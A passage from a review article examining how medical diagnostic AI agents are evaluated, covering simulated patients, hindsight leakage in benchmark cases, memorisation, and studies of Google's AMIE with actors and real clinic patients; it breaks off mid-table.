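The aim was to change how the simulated patients talk without changing what is wrong with them. A checking step therefore splits each reply into separate medical claims and compares them with the patient's record. If the record doesn't support a claim, the patient model has to rewrite the reply. The table shows five of the seven models.

| Model | Accuracy, easy patients | Accuracy, difficult patients | Change in points | Increase in turns |
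|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | −15.3 | 34.5% |
| Meditron-70B | 78.4% | 62.8% | −15.6 | 35.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | −21.6 | 48.8% |
| BioMistral-7B | 64.2% | 41.8% | −22.4 | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | −24.5 | 55.1% |

All seven models lost between 15 and 25 points, and their interviews became a third to a half longer. Medical training did little to reduce the loss, since Meditron lost about as much as the general model of similar size. Qwen-2.5-72B lost 9.7 points with one communication problem and 18.0 with three.

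Mansouri and colleagues also sorted the wrong diagnoses by cause. In 43.6%, irrelevant talk had misled the model. For instance, a patient with pneumonia who rambles about a family trip may lead the model to consider travel-related infections. In 38.2%, the model had failed to clarify an everyday expression such as "sugar problems". Premature closure accounted for the remaining 18.2%.

This is good evidence that easy patients raise accuracy after questioning, but it doesn't show how much of the *gain* from questioning is false. Mansouri and colleagues didn't test diagnosis from the opening complaint alone, and a vague complaint would lower that score too. Suppose Meditron scored 40% from a clear complaint and 30% from a vague one. Its gain from questioning would then shrink by only 5.6 points, from 38.4 to 32.8, although its accuracy after questioning fell by 15.6 points. If it scored only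 20% from the vague complaint, the gain would be larger with difficult patients than with easy ones. The right control is to test diagnosis with and without questioning on both kinds of patient.

The size of the loss also depends on how easy the easy patients were. Mansouri and colleagues told their easy patients to use correct medical terms, such as "epigastric pain" for a stomach ache, and to disclose everything at once. Sanghvi and colleagues told their patient model to use plain language, so their scores are probably less inflated. The difficult patients follow written descriptions of each severity level, and nobody has matched the mix of levels to how often real patients behave that way. All seven models are fairly old, and the larger ones lost less, so current models may lose less too.

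Han, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedConceal* that patients often keep fears, misconceptions and practical obstacles to themselves unless a clinician draws them out skilfully. If a simulated patient admits to heavy drinking the first time anyone asks, a blunt agent can look as good as a tactful one. Experiments with such patients can test whether an agent knows what to ask, but not whether real patients would answer it honestly.

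### A patient who believes the wrong diagnosis

Many people consult a chatbot with a diagnosis already in mind. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) simulated this with 1,273 exam questions and six older models. In the standard condition, the simulated patient described the case neutrally. In the biased condition, the patient adopted one of the wrong answers and kept to it through all three rounds, stressing the facts that fitted it and still mentioning the facts against it, but giving them less weight.

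| Model | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Share of errors matching the patient's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 46.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.0% | 25.0% | 81.0% |

With three wrong options, about a third of errors would match the patient's belief by chance. For GPT-3.5, 81% did, which means that when it was wrong, it had mostly adopted the patient's diagnosis. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects recovered only 2.5 to 5.5 points.

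Having a second model read the finished conversation and give the diagnosis helped much more. With OpenAI's o1-mini as the second model, accuracy in GPT-3.5's interviews with biased patients rose from 25.0% to 63.7%. Some of this gain came from o1-mini being better at diagnosis, since it also added 14.5 points with neutral patients. When GPT-4o did the interviews, adding o1-mini did not improve accuracy with biased patients.

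Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their design may exaggerate the harm. Few real patients hold a wrong belief as firmly as the simulated ones did. A language model also chose the most misleading wrong answer for each simulated patient to believe, and that answer was one of the four options. But the simulated patients were unrealistically easy to diagnose in one way, because they used technical phrases such as "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve".

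The experiment also provides little evidence about asking questions, because the patient gave a detailed account, including test findings, at the start. With neutral patients, accuracy after the conversation was within six points of accuracy from the written question. The results do show that a benchmark containing only neutral patients can overstate interactive accuracy, particularly for weaker models. An experimenter could check for this by giving some of the simulated patients mistaken beliefs and reporting the results for those patients separately.

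### Test results on request

A patient model that is given the whole case may recite a scan report when asked, as MedClarify's did. Indirect evidence suggests that this affects results, since MedClarify's advantage was largest when the missing information was a test result. Studies can control for this by giving the patient model only what a real patient could know, keeping test results with a separate gatekeeper, and reporting a separate score for interviews without tests.

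Even when the roles are separated, the doctor agent can still receive information that gives away part of the answer. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,428 cases built from real visits to general practitioners, with test results stored apart from the patient's own knowledge. But the doctor agent's instructions list the examinations and tests available for each case. The average case has about three tests, out of 584 different tests across the collection, so the list reveals what the real doctor thought worth ordering. If a tired patient's list contains only a thyroid test, the agent has a strong hint before it asks anything.

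Nobody has measured the effect of this hint. If only the interviewing agent saw the list, the hint would produce a false gain, but if the agent also saw it in the opening-complaint condition, the hint would raise that score too. Replacing the list with one standard menu for all cases would remove the problem. The hint didn't make the task easy, since average accuracy still fell by 7.0 points when the models had to order tests themselves instead of receiving the results at the start.

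### What "I don't know" gives away

Teaching cases and exam questions mostly include facts that bear on the diagnosis. When a simulated patient replies "I don't know" because the case doesn't cover a topic, the agent may learn that the case writer didn't consider that topic important.

Take the patient with chest pain and a 20% chance of acute coronary syndrome. Suppose that authors say whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw in 70% of cases of coronary syndrome, but in only 10% of cases of reflux or muscle strain. The agent asks, and the patient says "I don't know." The probability of coronary syndrome is now

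(0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.077

or about 8%. Earlier, with a missed case ten times as bad as a needless referral, the agent referred anyone above 9%. It would now send this patient home, although he has said nothing about his pain. A real patient's "I don't know" would justify no such change.

Some agents have instructions that could exploit this. Sanghvi and colleagues tell the question-writing part of their agent to change its line of inquiry after an "I don't know". That is a sensible way to avoid wasting turns, but with a real patient the agent could abandon an important topic. For example, a man who doesn't know whether his father had heart disease may still have inherited the risk.

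The leak is plausible but unmeasured. It could be tested by giving a model the opening complaint and a list of the questions that the simulated patient answered with "I don't know", but none of the informative answers. If the model diagnosed more accurately than from the complaint alone, the "I don't know" answers would be leaking information. The list would have to come from an agent that asks every patient the same fixed questions, because the choice of questions could itself be a clue. Adding ordinary, irrelevant facts and plain negative answers to the cases would reduce the leak.

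### Changing the patient model

If an agent's score depends on the habits of one patient model, the score should change when that model is replaced. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) includes this check for agents that choose a hospital department. Three physicians first played patients, and GPT-4o behaved most like them among the models tested. When the researchers then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Chat as the patient, accuracy changed over the rounds in much the same way.

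That is reassuring about one task and two patient models. But two models can share a fault. If both simulate clear, cooperative patients, swapping them won't show how much the agent depends on cooperation, so the experimenter also has to vary the patient's manner.

Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, studied 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. They then built a simulator that separately controls clinical content, emotion, conversational strategy and style. To test triage, four models rated urgency for five types of patient across 1,164 cases that clinicians had graded. Communication style significantly changed the ratings, so an average from one type of patient can hide which patients the agent serves badly.

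### Why realistic patients are not enough

Researchers usually defend a simulated patient by asking clinicians whether it seems realistic. In the general-practice benchmark, two senior physicians reviewed 32 complete dialogues. Chen and colleagues report that 96.9% of the patient's turns were consistent with the record and 93.8% were plausible for a real patient, and that the patient kept to the assigned personality in 87.5% of the dialogues. The two physicians agreed closely, and the audit was careful, though small.

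A simulator can get high ratings and still have a lot of room for improvement. *PatientSim* (2025) describes a simulator that four clinicians rated 3.89 out of 4 on average. Won and colleagues later modified it to make patients describe their symptoms more vaguely, then showed three physicians pairs of replies without saying which was which. Across 41 dialogues, the physicians preferred the vaguer reply in 46.3% of cases and the original in 24.4%, and rated the rest as comparable. This preference is uncertain because the physicians agreed with one another little more than they would by chance (0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The low agreement also suggests that clinicians find it hard to judge realism from a single reply.

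A simulated patient can also invent facts without lowering its realism rating. When Mansouri and colleagues removed the checking step from their patient model, it made up symptoms in 24.2% of replies, compared with 6.7% for the full system. Yet the version without checking scored slightly higher for realism, at 4.18 out of 5 against 4.05. An invented symptom can sound natural and still lead the agent to a wrong diagnosis, or to a correct one based on false information.

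A more basic problem would remain even with better ratings, because raters judge whether a patient could talk this way, while accuracy in a clinic depends on how many patients do. Some real people answer every question clearly and truthfully, so a clinician would rightly call a simulated patient who does this realistic, but a benchmark with a thousand such patients would still overstate how well an agent will do. Fifteen people trying to tell Matos and colleagues' simulated conversations from real ones were right only 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, yet the urgency ratings still depended on communication style.

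Replacing the simulated patient with a person tests whether a result transfers. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes an agent that was trained on simulated patients and then tested with psychiatrists playing the patients. The psychiatrists held back important facts, such as how earlier treatments had worked, until the agent had built rapport and asked specifically. Independent raters scored the trained agent above the original model in 46 of 60 matched pairs. The benefit of training therefore carried over to human actors, at least in interview quality. However, the ratings did not measure diagnostic accuracy, and psychiatrists know better than most patients which facts matter.

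### Patients who know too little

A simulated patient can also make questioning look less useful than it is. A man with chest pain can take a breath to find out whether breathing in hurts, but a patient model restricted to the case text must answer "I don't know" if the case's author left this out. The simulated patient used by Sanghvi and colleagues often replied this way, so many good questions probably yielded no information.

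Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both errors in *TeleMedBench*. Their patient model normally treats a missing fact as unknown, not as a "no". It is allowed to add a small detail that fits the case if the patient would clearly know it, but not to make up test results. Depending on which of three models judged them, 97.9% to 99.5% of the patient's checkable replies agreed with the record. These scores leave out anything the record doesn't cover, so they can't show whether the added details are harmless. The highest score also came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which played the patient.

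Real patients also bring things up without being asked. Zhu and colleagues took 417 cases based on real Chinese online consultations and extracted what the patient had asked, disclosed, corrected or decided in the original conversations. They found between six and seven such items per case, and classed 88% of the speakers as proactive. But Mansouri and colleagues told their simulated patients not to volunteer symptoms. An agent that asks few questions might do better with real people than with those patients, because real people would volunteer some of the facts it didn't ask about. The benefit of asking more would then be smaller than the simulation suggests, even though accuracy after the interview would be higher.

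## False gains from cases written after the diagnosis

A simulated patient can make an agent look better than it is, even if the patient is forgetful, vague and unaware of its diagnosis, because its answers come from a written case. Many cases are based on discharge summaries, which hospital doctors write when patients leave. By then the doctor knows which complaints mattered and gives them the most space. Information that is in a test case only because its author already knew the diagnosis is called hindsight leakage.

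*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) gives an invented example. The triage record describes a 68-year-old woman with weakness, a fast pulse, low blood pressure, no pain, and a history of high blood pressure and osteoarthritis. A summary written from her discharge record describes two days of black, tarry stools, lightheadedness on standing, and daily ibuprofen for knee pain. Black, tarry stools are a classic sign of bleeding in the gut, and ibuprofen can cause such bleeding, so the summary makes the diagnosis easy to guess without naming it.

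A good interviewer might have learned both facts when the patient arrived. We can't tell from the text alone whether she mentioned them then or the author picked them out later. If a simulated patient answers from this summary, the agent gets the selected facts only by asking, so those facts make questioning look more useful than it is.

### Three routes for hindsight

Zhu, Li and Mao's audit, HindAudit, used 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database from one US hospital. The final diagnoses fell into 50 common categories, so a random guess would be right about 2% of the time. The researchers examined three routes by which hindsight could reach an agent:

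- **The diagnosis given to the simulator.** Like SDBench's gatekeeper, the simulators that make up missing test results usually have the final diagnosis in their instructions.
- **The history given to the simulator.** The simulator usually also has the patient's history from the discharge summary.
- **The case text given to the agent.** This is often a description that a language model has rewritten from the discharge record.

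To test the effect of the case text, the researchers gave models different descriptions of the same admission. One, the discharge history, was the part of the discharge summary before the physical examination. For another, the benchmark-style summary, a language model condensed the record. Its instructions, taken from an existing simulated clinic called DiagGym, were to leave out everything after arrival and not to imply a diagnosis.

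The comparison text contained roughly what staff knew at triage. It combined the triage nurse's record (complaint, vital signs, pain score and urgency) with the patient's sex, allergies, past illnesses and family history. An even shorter version gave only sex and complaint.

Four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters read each text and chose among the 50 categories without asking any questions. The table gives their top-1 accuracy. All results except those from the replication are based on 1,053 patients.

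| Test | Sex and complaint | Triage-time text | Benchmark-style summary | Discharge history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, single answer | 25.2% | 25.4% | 39.7% | 45.3% |
| Same, diagnosis names deleted | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% |
| Replication on 1,091 other patients | 23.5% | 25.0% | 36.2% | 43.1% |

Diagnostic accuracy was about 14 points higher with the benchmark-style summary than with the triage-time text, and about 20 points higher with the discharge history. Writing style explains little of this difference, since accuracy rose by only 1.5 points when the researchers had a model rewrite the triage-time text as a narrative.

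The researchers found these gaps while exploring the data, after their planned tests had failed to find leakage. They therefore registered a replication, specifying before they ran it that both gaps had to be statistically significant and at least 5 points. The result held in patients whose records no language model had yet analysed, with gaps of 11.1 and 18.1 points. These patients came from the same hospital and selection process, so results at other hospitals could differ.

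The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. When the prompt was reworded, one model's gaps fell from 14.9 to 10.0 points and from 20.7 to 7.1. The gaps also varied by disease. The summary helped most with conditions that doctors usually confirm by a scan or procedure, such as intestinal obstruction (48 points) and stroke caused by a blocked artery (34 points). It didn't help with headache or with nausea and vomiting, where the complaint is nearly the same as the diagnosis.

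### Why deleting the diagnosis doesn't remove the clues

Benchmark builders commonly reject or edit any case that names the disease. When Zhu and colleagues applied DiagGym's filter, it rejected 34.6% of the summaries, but 46.9% of those that passed still contained a word from the diagnosis. Deleting these words from every text lowered all the accuracy scores by 3 to 5 points and left the gaps between them unchanged.

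The researchers then trained a simple word-counting classifier on the summaries and deleted diagnosis names together with words about tests, treatment, the hospital stay and the patient's history. The classifier was still right in 49.9% of cases, compared with 35.8% from the chief complaint alone. It relied mostly on abbreviations and on descriptions of symptoms, such as "melena" for gastrointestinal bleeding and "flatus" for intestinal obstruction. Removing all such words would also remove the symptoms that a diagnosis depends on.

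Replacing a disease's name with a placeholder can even add a clue. It raised the classifier's accuracy from 49.1% to 52.5%, probably because the placeholders showed how often and where the author had named the disease. *MMRareBench* (2026), a rare-disease benchmark, uses such placeholders. The choice between placeholders and deletion hardly affected the language models in HindAudit, so the harm may be small.

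Treatment can be another clue to the diagnosis. According to Zhu and colleagues, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited tests of rare-disease diagnosis and found that language models inferred the disease from treatments mentioned in the case. For example, enzyme replacement therapy points to a small group of inherited disorders. In HindAudit's common emergencies, deleting treatment words changed the classifier's accuracy by less than a point. Treatments for common conditions are probably less specific, so a filter that works on emergency cases could fail on rare diseases.

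A record may also contain the doctors' suspicions. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave models an expert's list of possible diagnoses that included the correct one. The models then listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain probably came from copying, and an agent could likewise copy a suspicion left in a case history.

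### Effects on agents that gather information

HindAudit also tested six agents that read one of the texts and could then order up to eight examinations, receiving real results from the patient's record. They averaged 30.7% with the triage-time text, 37.9% with the benchmark-style summary and 43.2% with the discharge history, gains of 7.2 and 12.5 points over the triage-time text. Only two agents, which were of similar strength, swapped places in the ranking. Such benchmarks may therefore still be useful for comparing models, even if their scores are too high.

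Five of these models had also diagnosed the same patients without ordering anything. Comparing their published accuracies shows what hindsight does to the apparent value of gathering information:

| Mean of five models | Triage-time text | Benchmark-style summary | Discharge history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 23.9% | 38.6% | 44.2% |
| After ordering examinations | 29.1% | 36.5% | 42.1% |
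| Difference in points | +5.2 | −2.1 | −2.1 |

Examinations helped when the agents started with what staff knew at triage, but not when they started with a text written later. The prompts also differed between the two runs, so the exact differences in results are uncertain. But the pattern suggests that the later text can hide a real benefit of gathering information if the agent reads it at the start, and can inflate the measured benefit if a simulated patient reveals it in answers.

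### Why the gap is an upper bound

The triage-time text has no account of how the illness began and developed, because MIMIC-IV contains no emergency doctor's note written at the time. It also leaves out the patient's current medicines, and the triage nurse's description of the complaint is very short. Some of the 14-point gap must come from ordinary history that a competent doctor would have obtained within minutes. The rest is hindsight, and HindAudit can't show how much each contributes.

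This is a serious problem for research on questioning, because a good interview should provide the missing history. An agent that asks the woman with weakness about her stools deserves credit if she would have described them. To separate skill from hindsight, researchers would need notes or recordings made before anyone knew the diagnosis.

Some studies limit the case to what was known at a particular time. *EarlyDx* (2026) builds its cases from evidence available at admission. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, describes a study that tested OpenAI's o1 on 76 real emergency patients at three points in their care. At triage, the model had only the complaint, vital signs and a nursing note. Limiting cases this way keeps later findings out, but it doesn't show how the patient would have answered a question that nobody asked.

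### Simulated laboratory results

Benchmark builders have worried more about the simulator than about the case text. Nori and colleagues wrote that their gatekeeper removes the hindsight common in teaching cases. HindAudit tested whether simulated laboratory results reveal too much when the simulator is given the diagnosis.

The researchers trained statistical models, which they call judges, to predict a patient's diagnosis from laboratory results. They trained the judges only on real results so that the judges couldn't learn patterns peculiar to a simulator. They then gave the judges results from five simulators, with and without the diagnosis in the simulator's instructions. If including the diagnosis made a simulator's results reveal it, the judges should have predicted it better from those results.

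The largest increase in accuracy was 1.4 percentage points, and for the simulators that worked from a prompt there was no measurable effect. None of the five registered tests of simulators found the suspected leakage. Simulated results were in fact less informative than real ones. The researchers measured this as the share of the real signal that remained:

retention = (p simulated − 0.02) ÷ (p real − 0.02)

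Here p is the average probability the judge assigned to the correct category, and 0.02 is the probability expected by chance. The prompted simulators retained 16% to 32% of the signal when scored by the main judge, and 43% to 62% when scored by a more flexible one. DiagGym's simulator, which its developers trained on hospital records, retained 72% and 76%.

Simulators may still raise the scores of some agents. In most cases, the agents made little use of laboratory results, so a test of their scores was unlikely to detect a problem. The researchers therefore looked at 175 patients with conditions that blood and urine tests usually establish, such as kidney failure and hepatitis. Among these patients, an agent using a 32-billion-parameter model was 4.0 points more accurate when the simulator had the diagnosis and discharge history than when it had only the patient's sex and complaint. Compared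 with real results, the fully informed simulator raised the share of cases with the right category among the agent's top five by 8.0 points, but it raised top-1 accuracy by only 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

These results seem to conflict with the judges' findings. In the same 175 cases, the judge gave the correct category a probability of 0.110 from simulated results and 0.264 from real ones, a retention of about 37%. One possible explanation is that the simulator made patients too typical. When a real result was normal but would usually be abnormal in that disease, the fully informed simulator made it abnormal 61% of the time, compared with 39% for the simulator that knew only sex and complaint. For example, the simulator might give raised liver enzymes to a hepatitis patient whose real levels were normal. This would help an agent looking for one decisive value, even if the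 other results were less informative.

This evidence is tentative. The researchers chose the group of patients after the main test and didn't correct for multiple comparisons. They also changed the diagnosis and the history together, so we can't attribute the 4.0 points to either alone.

HindAudit tested only laboratory results from simulators that ran on open models. It didn't test scans, biopsies or endoscopy reports, where a simulator that knows the diagnosis could choose wording that hints at it. It therefore gives some reassurance about simulated blood tests, but little about the biopsy and X-ray results that a proprietary model made up for SDBench.

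### Published cases in reference databases

A separate problem arises when an agent has access to the published report of the patient it is diagnosing. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger studied this in *Observed, Curated, Reused* (2026), using the Human Phenotype Ontology, a public reference that lists the symptoms of diseases and cites a source for each entry. Simple ranking programs compare a patient's symptoms with these lists. Curators often take the entries from case reports, and benchmark builders use the same reports as test cases.

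The researchers followed 991 cases through successive releases of the database. They scored each case as 1 if the correct disease came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. The average was 0.26 just before the database first cited the report describing the patient and 0.84 once it did. When they removed everything in the new release that cited the report, the average fell to 0.05.

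The last figure somewhat overstates the dependence, because the researchers also removed facts that other papers supported. When they counted only facts with no other source, the estimated effect of the patient's report fell from 0.79 to 0.37, which is still large. Adding unrelated papers raised scores by only 0.002, so general growth of the database doesn't explain the effect.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) checked 370 patients from a rare-disease benchmark and found that for 199 of them (54%), the reference entries for the correct disease cited the patient's own report. An agent that consults those entries could show a false gain from questioning, because the match would become obvious only after the patient's answers revealed the published symptoms.

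### Published cases in training data

A language model may also have seen a case, with its answer, during training. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) searched a model's training text for 512-character passages that matched cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It found matches for 51 of 302 cases (16.9%), none published in 2022 or later. Accuracy was about the same on the older and newer cases, so memorisation probably didn't help much, although the search would miss a case retold in other words.

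*DiagnosisArena* (2025) also compared accuracy by year of publication and found no general sign of memorisation. One model, Baichuan-M1, did slightly worse on cases from 2024, which could mean that its training data included earlier cases. MAI-DxO did as well on recent cases as on older ones. These checks suggest that memorisation was not the main reason for high scores, but they provide little evidence about newer models trained on more recent text. Some study designs make it impossible to rule out memorisation. In *AI Consilium* (2026), for example, the models received the title and identifier of the published article before they discussed the case.

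The usual remedy is to test models on cases published after their training ended, which requires checking publication dates carefully. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) started with 1,372 skin-disease reports dated 2025 or later. The researchers dropped 96 of them (7.0%) because the text, or a preprint of it, had been public before 2025. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead updates its whole benchmark twice a year from recent case reports. New cases reduce memorisation but not hindsight leakage, because the person writing a new report also knew the diagnosis.

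An agent with web access can look up a published answer that its model never memorised. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) tested three commercial research agents on 100 MedQA exam questions and found leaked benchmark material in 60% of cases for Gemini Deep Research, 9% for Step and none for Valyu. But Gemini scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so the leaks couldn't have added much to its score. They could matter much more on cases that a model can't solve without search.

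Memorisation can either reduce or inflate the measured gain from questioning. If a model recognises a case from its first sentence, it scores higher on the opening complaint alone, which leaves less room for improvement. If it needs a few more details to recognise the case, questioning will appear to improve its diagnosis when the answers only helped it recall the case. Researchers could check for this by measuring the gain separately on cases published before and after the model's training ended. The checks described here compared only overall accuracy.

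## Results with actors, patients and the public

Researchers have also tested questioning agents on actors playing patients, on people about to see a doctor, and on members of the public. Hindsight leakage remains possible with actors, because they work from written cases whose writers knew the diagnosis. But actors understand and answer questions as people do, and real patients don't work from a script.

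### AMIE and patient actors

Google has tested its agent AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) in a series of studies with people. Google trained the first version on medical questions, transcripts of real consultations, and conversations in which the model played both doctor and patient. Before each reply, AMIE summarised what the patient had said, listed possible diagnoses and noted what information was missing.

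In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios from India, Canada and the UK. For each scenario, an actor had two text chats of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE and the physician then each ranked three to ten possible diagnoses, and three specialists judged the lists.

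AMIE was significantly more accurate than the physicians, whether the specialists counted only the first diagnosis or up to the first ten. The physicians listed 5.4 diagnoses on average. This put them at a disadvantage when longer lists counted, but it doesn't explain AMIE's lead on the first diagnosis. The specialists also rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures of quality, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

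AMIE and the physicians both asked questions, so AMIE's lead doesn't show what questioning adds. The same is true of MAI-DxO's lead over physicians. AMIE's 159 scenarios also differed from ordinary practice, where much of the work is ruling out disease. Only ten mainly described patients with no new worrying diagnosis.

### Asking well or interpreting well

AMIE could have outperformed the physicians by asking better questions or by drawing better conclusions from the answers. To separate these explanations, Tu and colleagues also had AMIE make diagnoses from the physicians' chats.

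| Who interviewed the actor | Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE | AMIE | High |
| Physician | AMIE | About the same |
| Physician | Physician | Significantly lower |
| AMIE | Physician | Not tested |

AMIE diagnosed about as well from the physicians' interviews as from its own, so its advantage lay in interpreting the answers. An automated judge scored this comparison, but its overall results agreed well with the specialists'. The comparison did not include physicians diagnosing from AMIE's interviews, which would show whether doctors gain anything from reading them.

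In contrast, Ravenda and colleagues found that all six models they tested improved when given the interviews of a better interviewer. The two findings are compatible because the interviewers in that study differed a lot in skill, whereas AMIE and the physicians seem to have been about equally good at getting information from the actors. AMIE wrote more words than the physicians, but the actors said a similar amount to both, over a similar number of turns.

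Tu and colleagues also cut the chats off at various points and had AMIE diagnose from what remained. Both AMIE and the physicians had obtained enough information for an accurate list of possible diagnoses within the first ten turns. This is the study's closest comparison of more questions with fewer, and it suggests that the later questions added little to the diagnosis. However, an interviewer who knew that the chat would end early might have asked different questions.

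The physicians may have asked worse questions than usual because they had to type. They had only two practice sessions with the chat interface, and doctors rarely take a history that way. AMIE's questions may therefore have matched only those of doctors working below their normal standard.

A later experiment by Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), reported in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, removed most of this handicap. Ten physicians spoke to actors by video in 100 new scenarios, and a newer AMIE consulted on the same scenarios once by video and once by text. The video version used one agent to talk to the patient, another to keep track of the possible diagnoses and what to ask next, and a third to watch and listen for signs such as a cough or a tremor. Physicians who evaluated the consultations rated AMIE by video as on par with or better than the consulting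 physicians at history-taking, diagnosis, management and physical observation, but the actors preferred the physicians for rapport.

This study gives better evidence than the text study did that an agent can take a history as well as a primary care doctor. The physicians had to keep their cameras off because AMIE has no face, which may have reduced their advantage in rapport. Every interviewer again asked questions, so the study doesn't show whether the questioning itself improved diagnosis.

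*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (*Nature*, 2026) tested AMIE with actors in 100 scenarios. It is mostly about care after a diagnosis, over several visits, so it bears on questioning only indirectly. Its supplement does give a reason for caution about automated judges. When Gemini compared AMIE's management plans with reference plans, it preferred AMIE's in 75% to 95% of comparisons on average, depending on the method used to write the plans. The researchers treat this as a sign of a known bias towards machine-written text. Such a bias would matter less in the test with the physicians' chats, because AMIE wrote both of the lists compared there, which turned out about equal.

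### AMIE with patients in a clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before their visit. At the end of the chat, AMIE suggested diagnoses they might discuss with their doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in *The Lancet* in October 2026.

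Three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed each patient's records eight weeks after the visit and decided on the final diagnosis. Of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first for 55 (56%), in its top three for 73 (75%) and somewhere in its list for 88 (90%). These counts include eight patients for whom AMIE listed a condition very close, but not identical, to the final diagnosis.

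AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses used to measure its accuracy, a problem that actor studies avoid. In 52 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on the judgment of a clinician who may have already read AMIE's list. AMIE tended to be more accurate in these cases than in the 46 with a confirming test. The difference was not significant, and the untested cases may have been easier, but some of the agreement may have come from doctors following AMIE's suggestions.

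Brodeur and colleagues had no group of patients who went without AMIE, but they compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the doctor who saw the patient. They cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and put the plans in the same format. Three physicians then judged each pair without knowing which came from AMIE.

| | Doctor better | Equal | AMIE better |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of diagnoses | 18 | 67 | 13 |
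| Management plan | 26 | 47 | 25 |

In separate ratings, the doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. The doctors could examine the patient, read the medical record and usually read AMIE's interview, whereas AMIE had only the chat. AMIE did well to come close under those conditions. But with so many differences, the comparison can't show whether AMIE asks better or worse questions than a doctor.

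### What changed as AMIE asked more

The clinic study's most relevant evidence on questioning comes from AMIE's internal notes. At every turn, AMIE recorded a list of possible diagnoses with their probabilities, so Brodeur and colleagues could follow each chat as it developed. A second model, which was given the final diagnosis, scored each list.

In the 55 chats that ended with the right diagnosis ranked first, AMIE's list was already much more accurate at the first turn than in the 43 unsuccessful chats, and it improved as the conversation went on. In the unsuccessful chats, accuracy was about the same at the end as at the start.

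Sorting chats by how they ended exaggerates this contrast, because any chat that happened to improve is more likely to land in the successful group. Still, the conversations probably helped on balance. If the patients' answers had only shuffled AMIE's list at random, accuracy should have fallen enough in the unsuccessful chats to cancel the gains, but it didn't fall noticeably. This seems to be the best evidence from real patients that an agent's diagnoses improve during its own interview, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AMIE's questions rather than from what the patients would have volunteered anyway.

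AMIE's confidence rose and its entropy fell in both groups, and uncertainty did not differ significantly between them. The drop in entropy therefore could not be used to identify wrong diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues compare the pattern to premature closure in physicians.

In two chats, the complaint recorded for the appointment was not what the patient really wanted to discuss, a problem that written cases rarely include. One patient had a concern related to pregnancy and the other a mental health concern, and the researchers had to exclude both patients under the study's rules. An agent that had answered from the recorded complaint would have addressed the wrong problem.

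### Safety in the clinic

A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk of harm, became very distressed or asked to stop. None of the 100 chats met these criteria. That is encouraging, but with only 100 chats, the true rate could still be about 3%.

The supervising physicians did step in with remarks three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. The first two remarks concerned urgency, where a missed question could do the most harm. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which appeared after the *Lancet* publication, reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats.

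The study couldn't test whether AMIE recognises an emergency, because clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care, and AMIE sent nobody to emergency care. Patients also needed a laptop or desktop computer and had to speak English as their main language. In earlier simulations by Tu and colleagues, AMIE's diagnoses were worse for patients with low English literacy, so the clinic study left out some of the people most likely to have trouble with AMIE.

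Patients tended to rate the conversation lower than actors had in earlier AMIE studies, and fewer than half thought AMIE was honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Patients who doubt that their answers will stay private may leave out something embarrassing, but an actor with a script has no reason to.

### A randomized trial of a history-taking chatbot

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study with a proper control group. The researchers randomly assigned patients at two hospitals in western China to use a chatbot called PreA on their own, to use it with help from staff, or to go straight to a specialist. The analysis covered 2,069 participants, about a fifth of whom were relatives or other carers answering for the patient. PreA asked about the illness for around nine turns,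 then wrote the specialist a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
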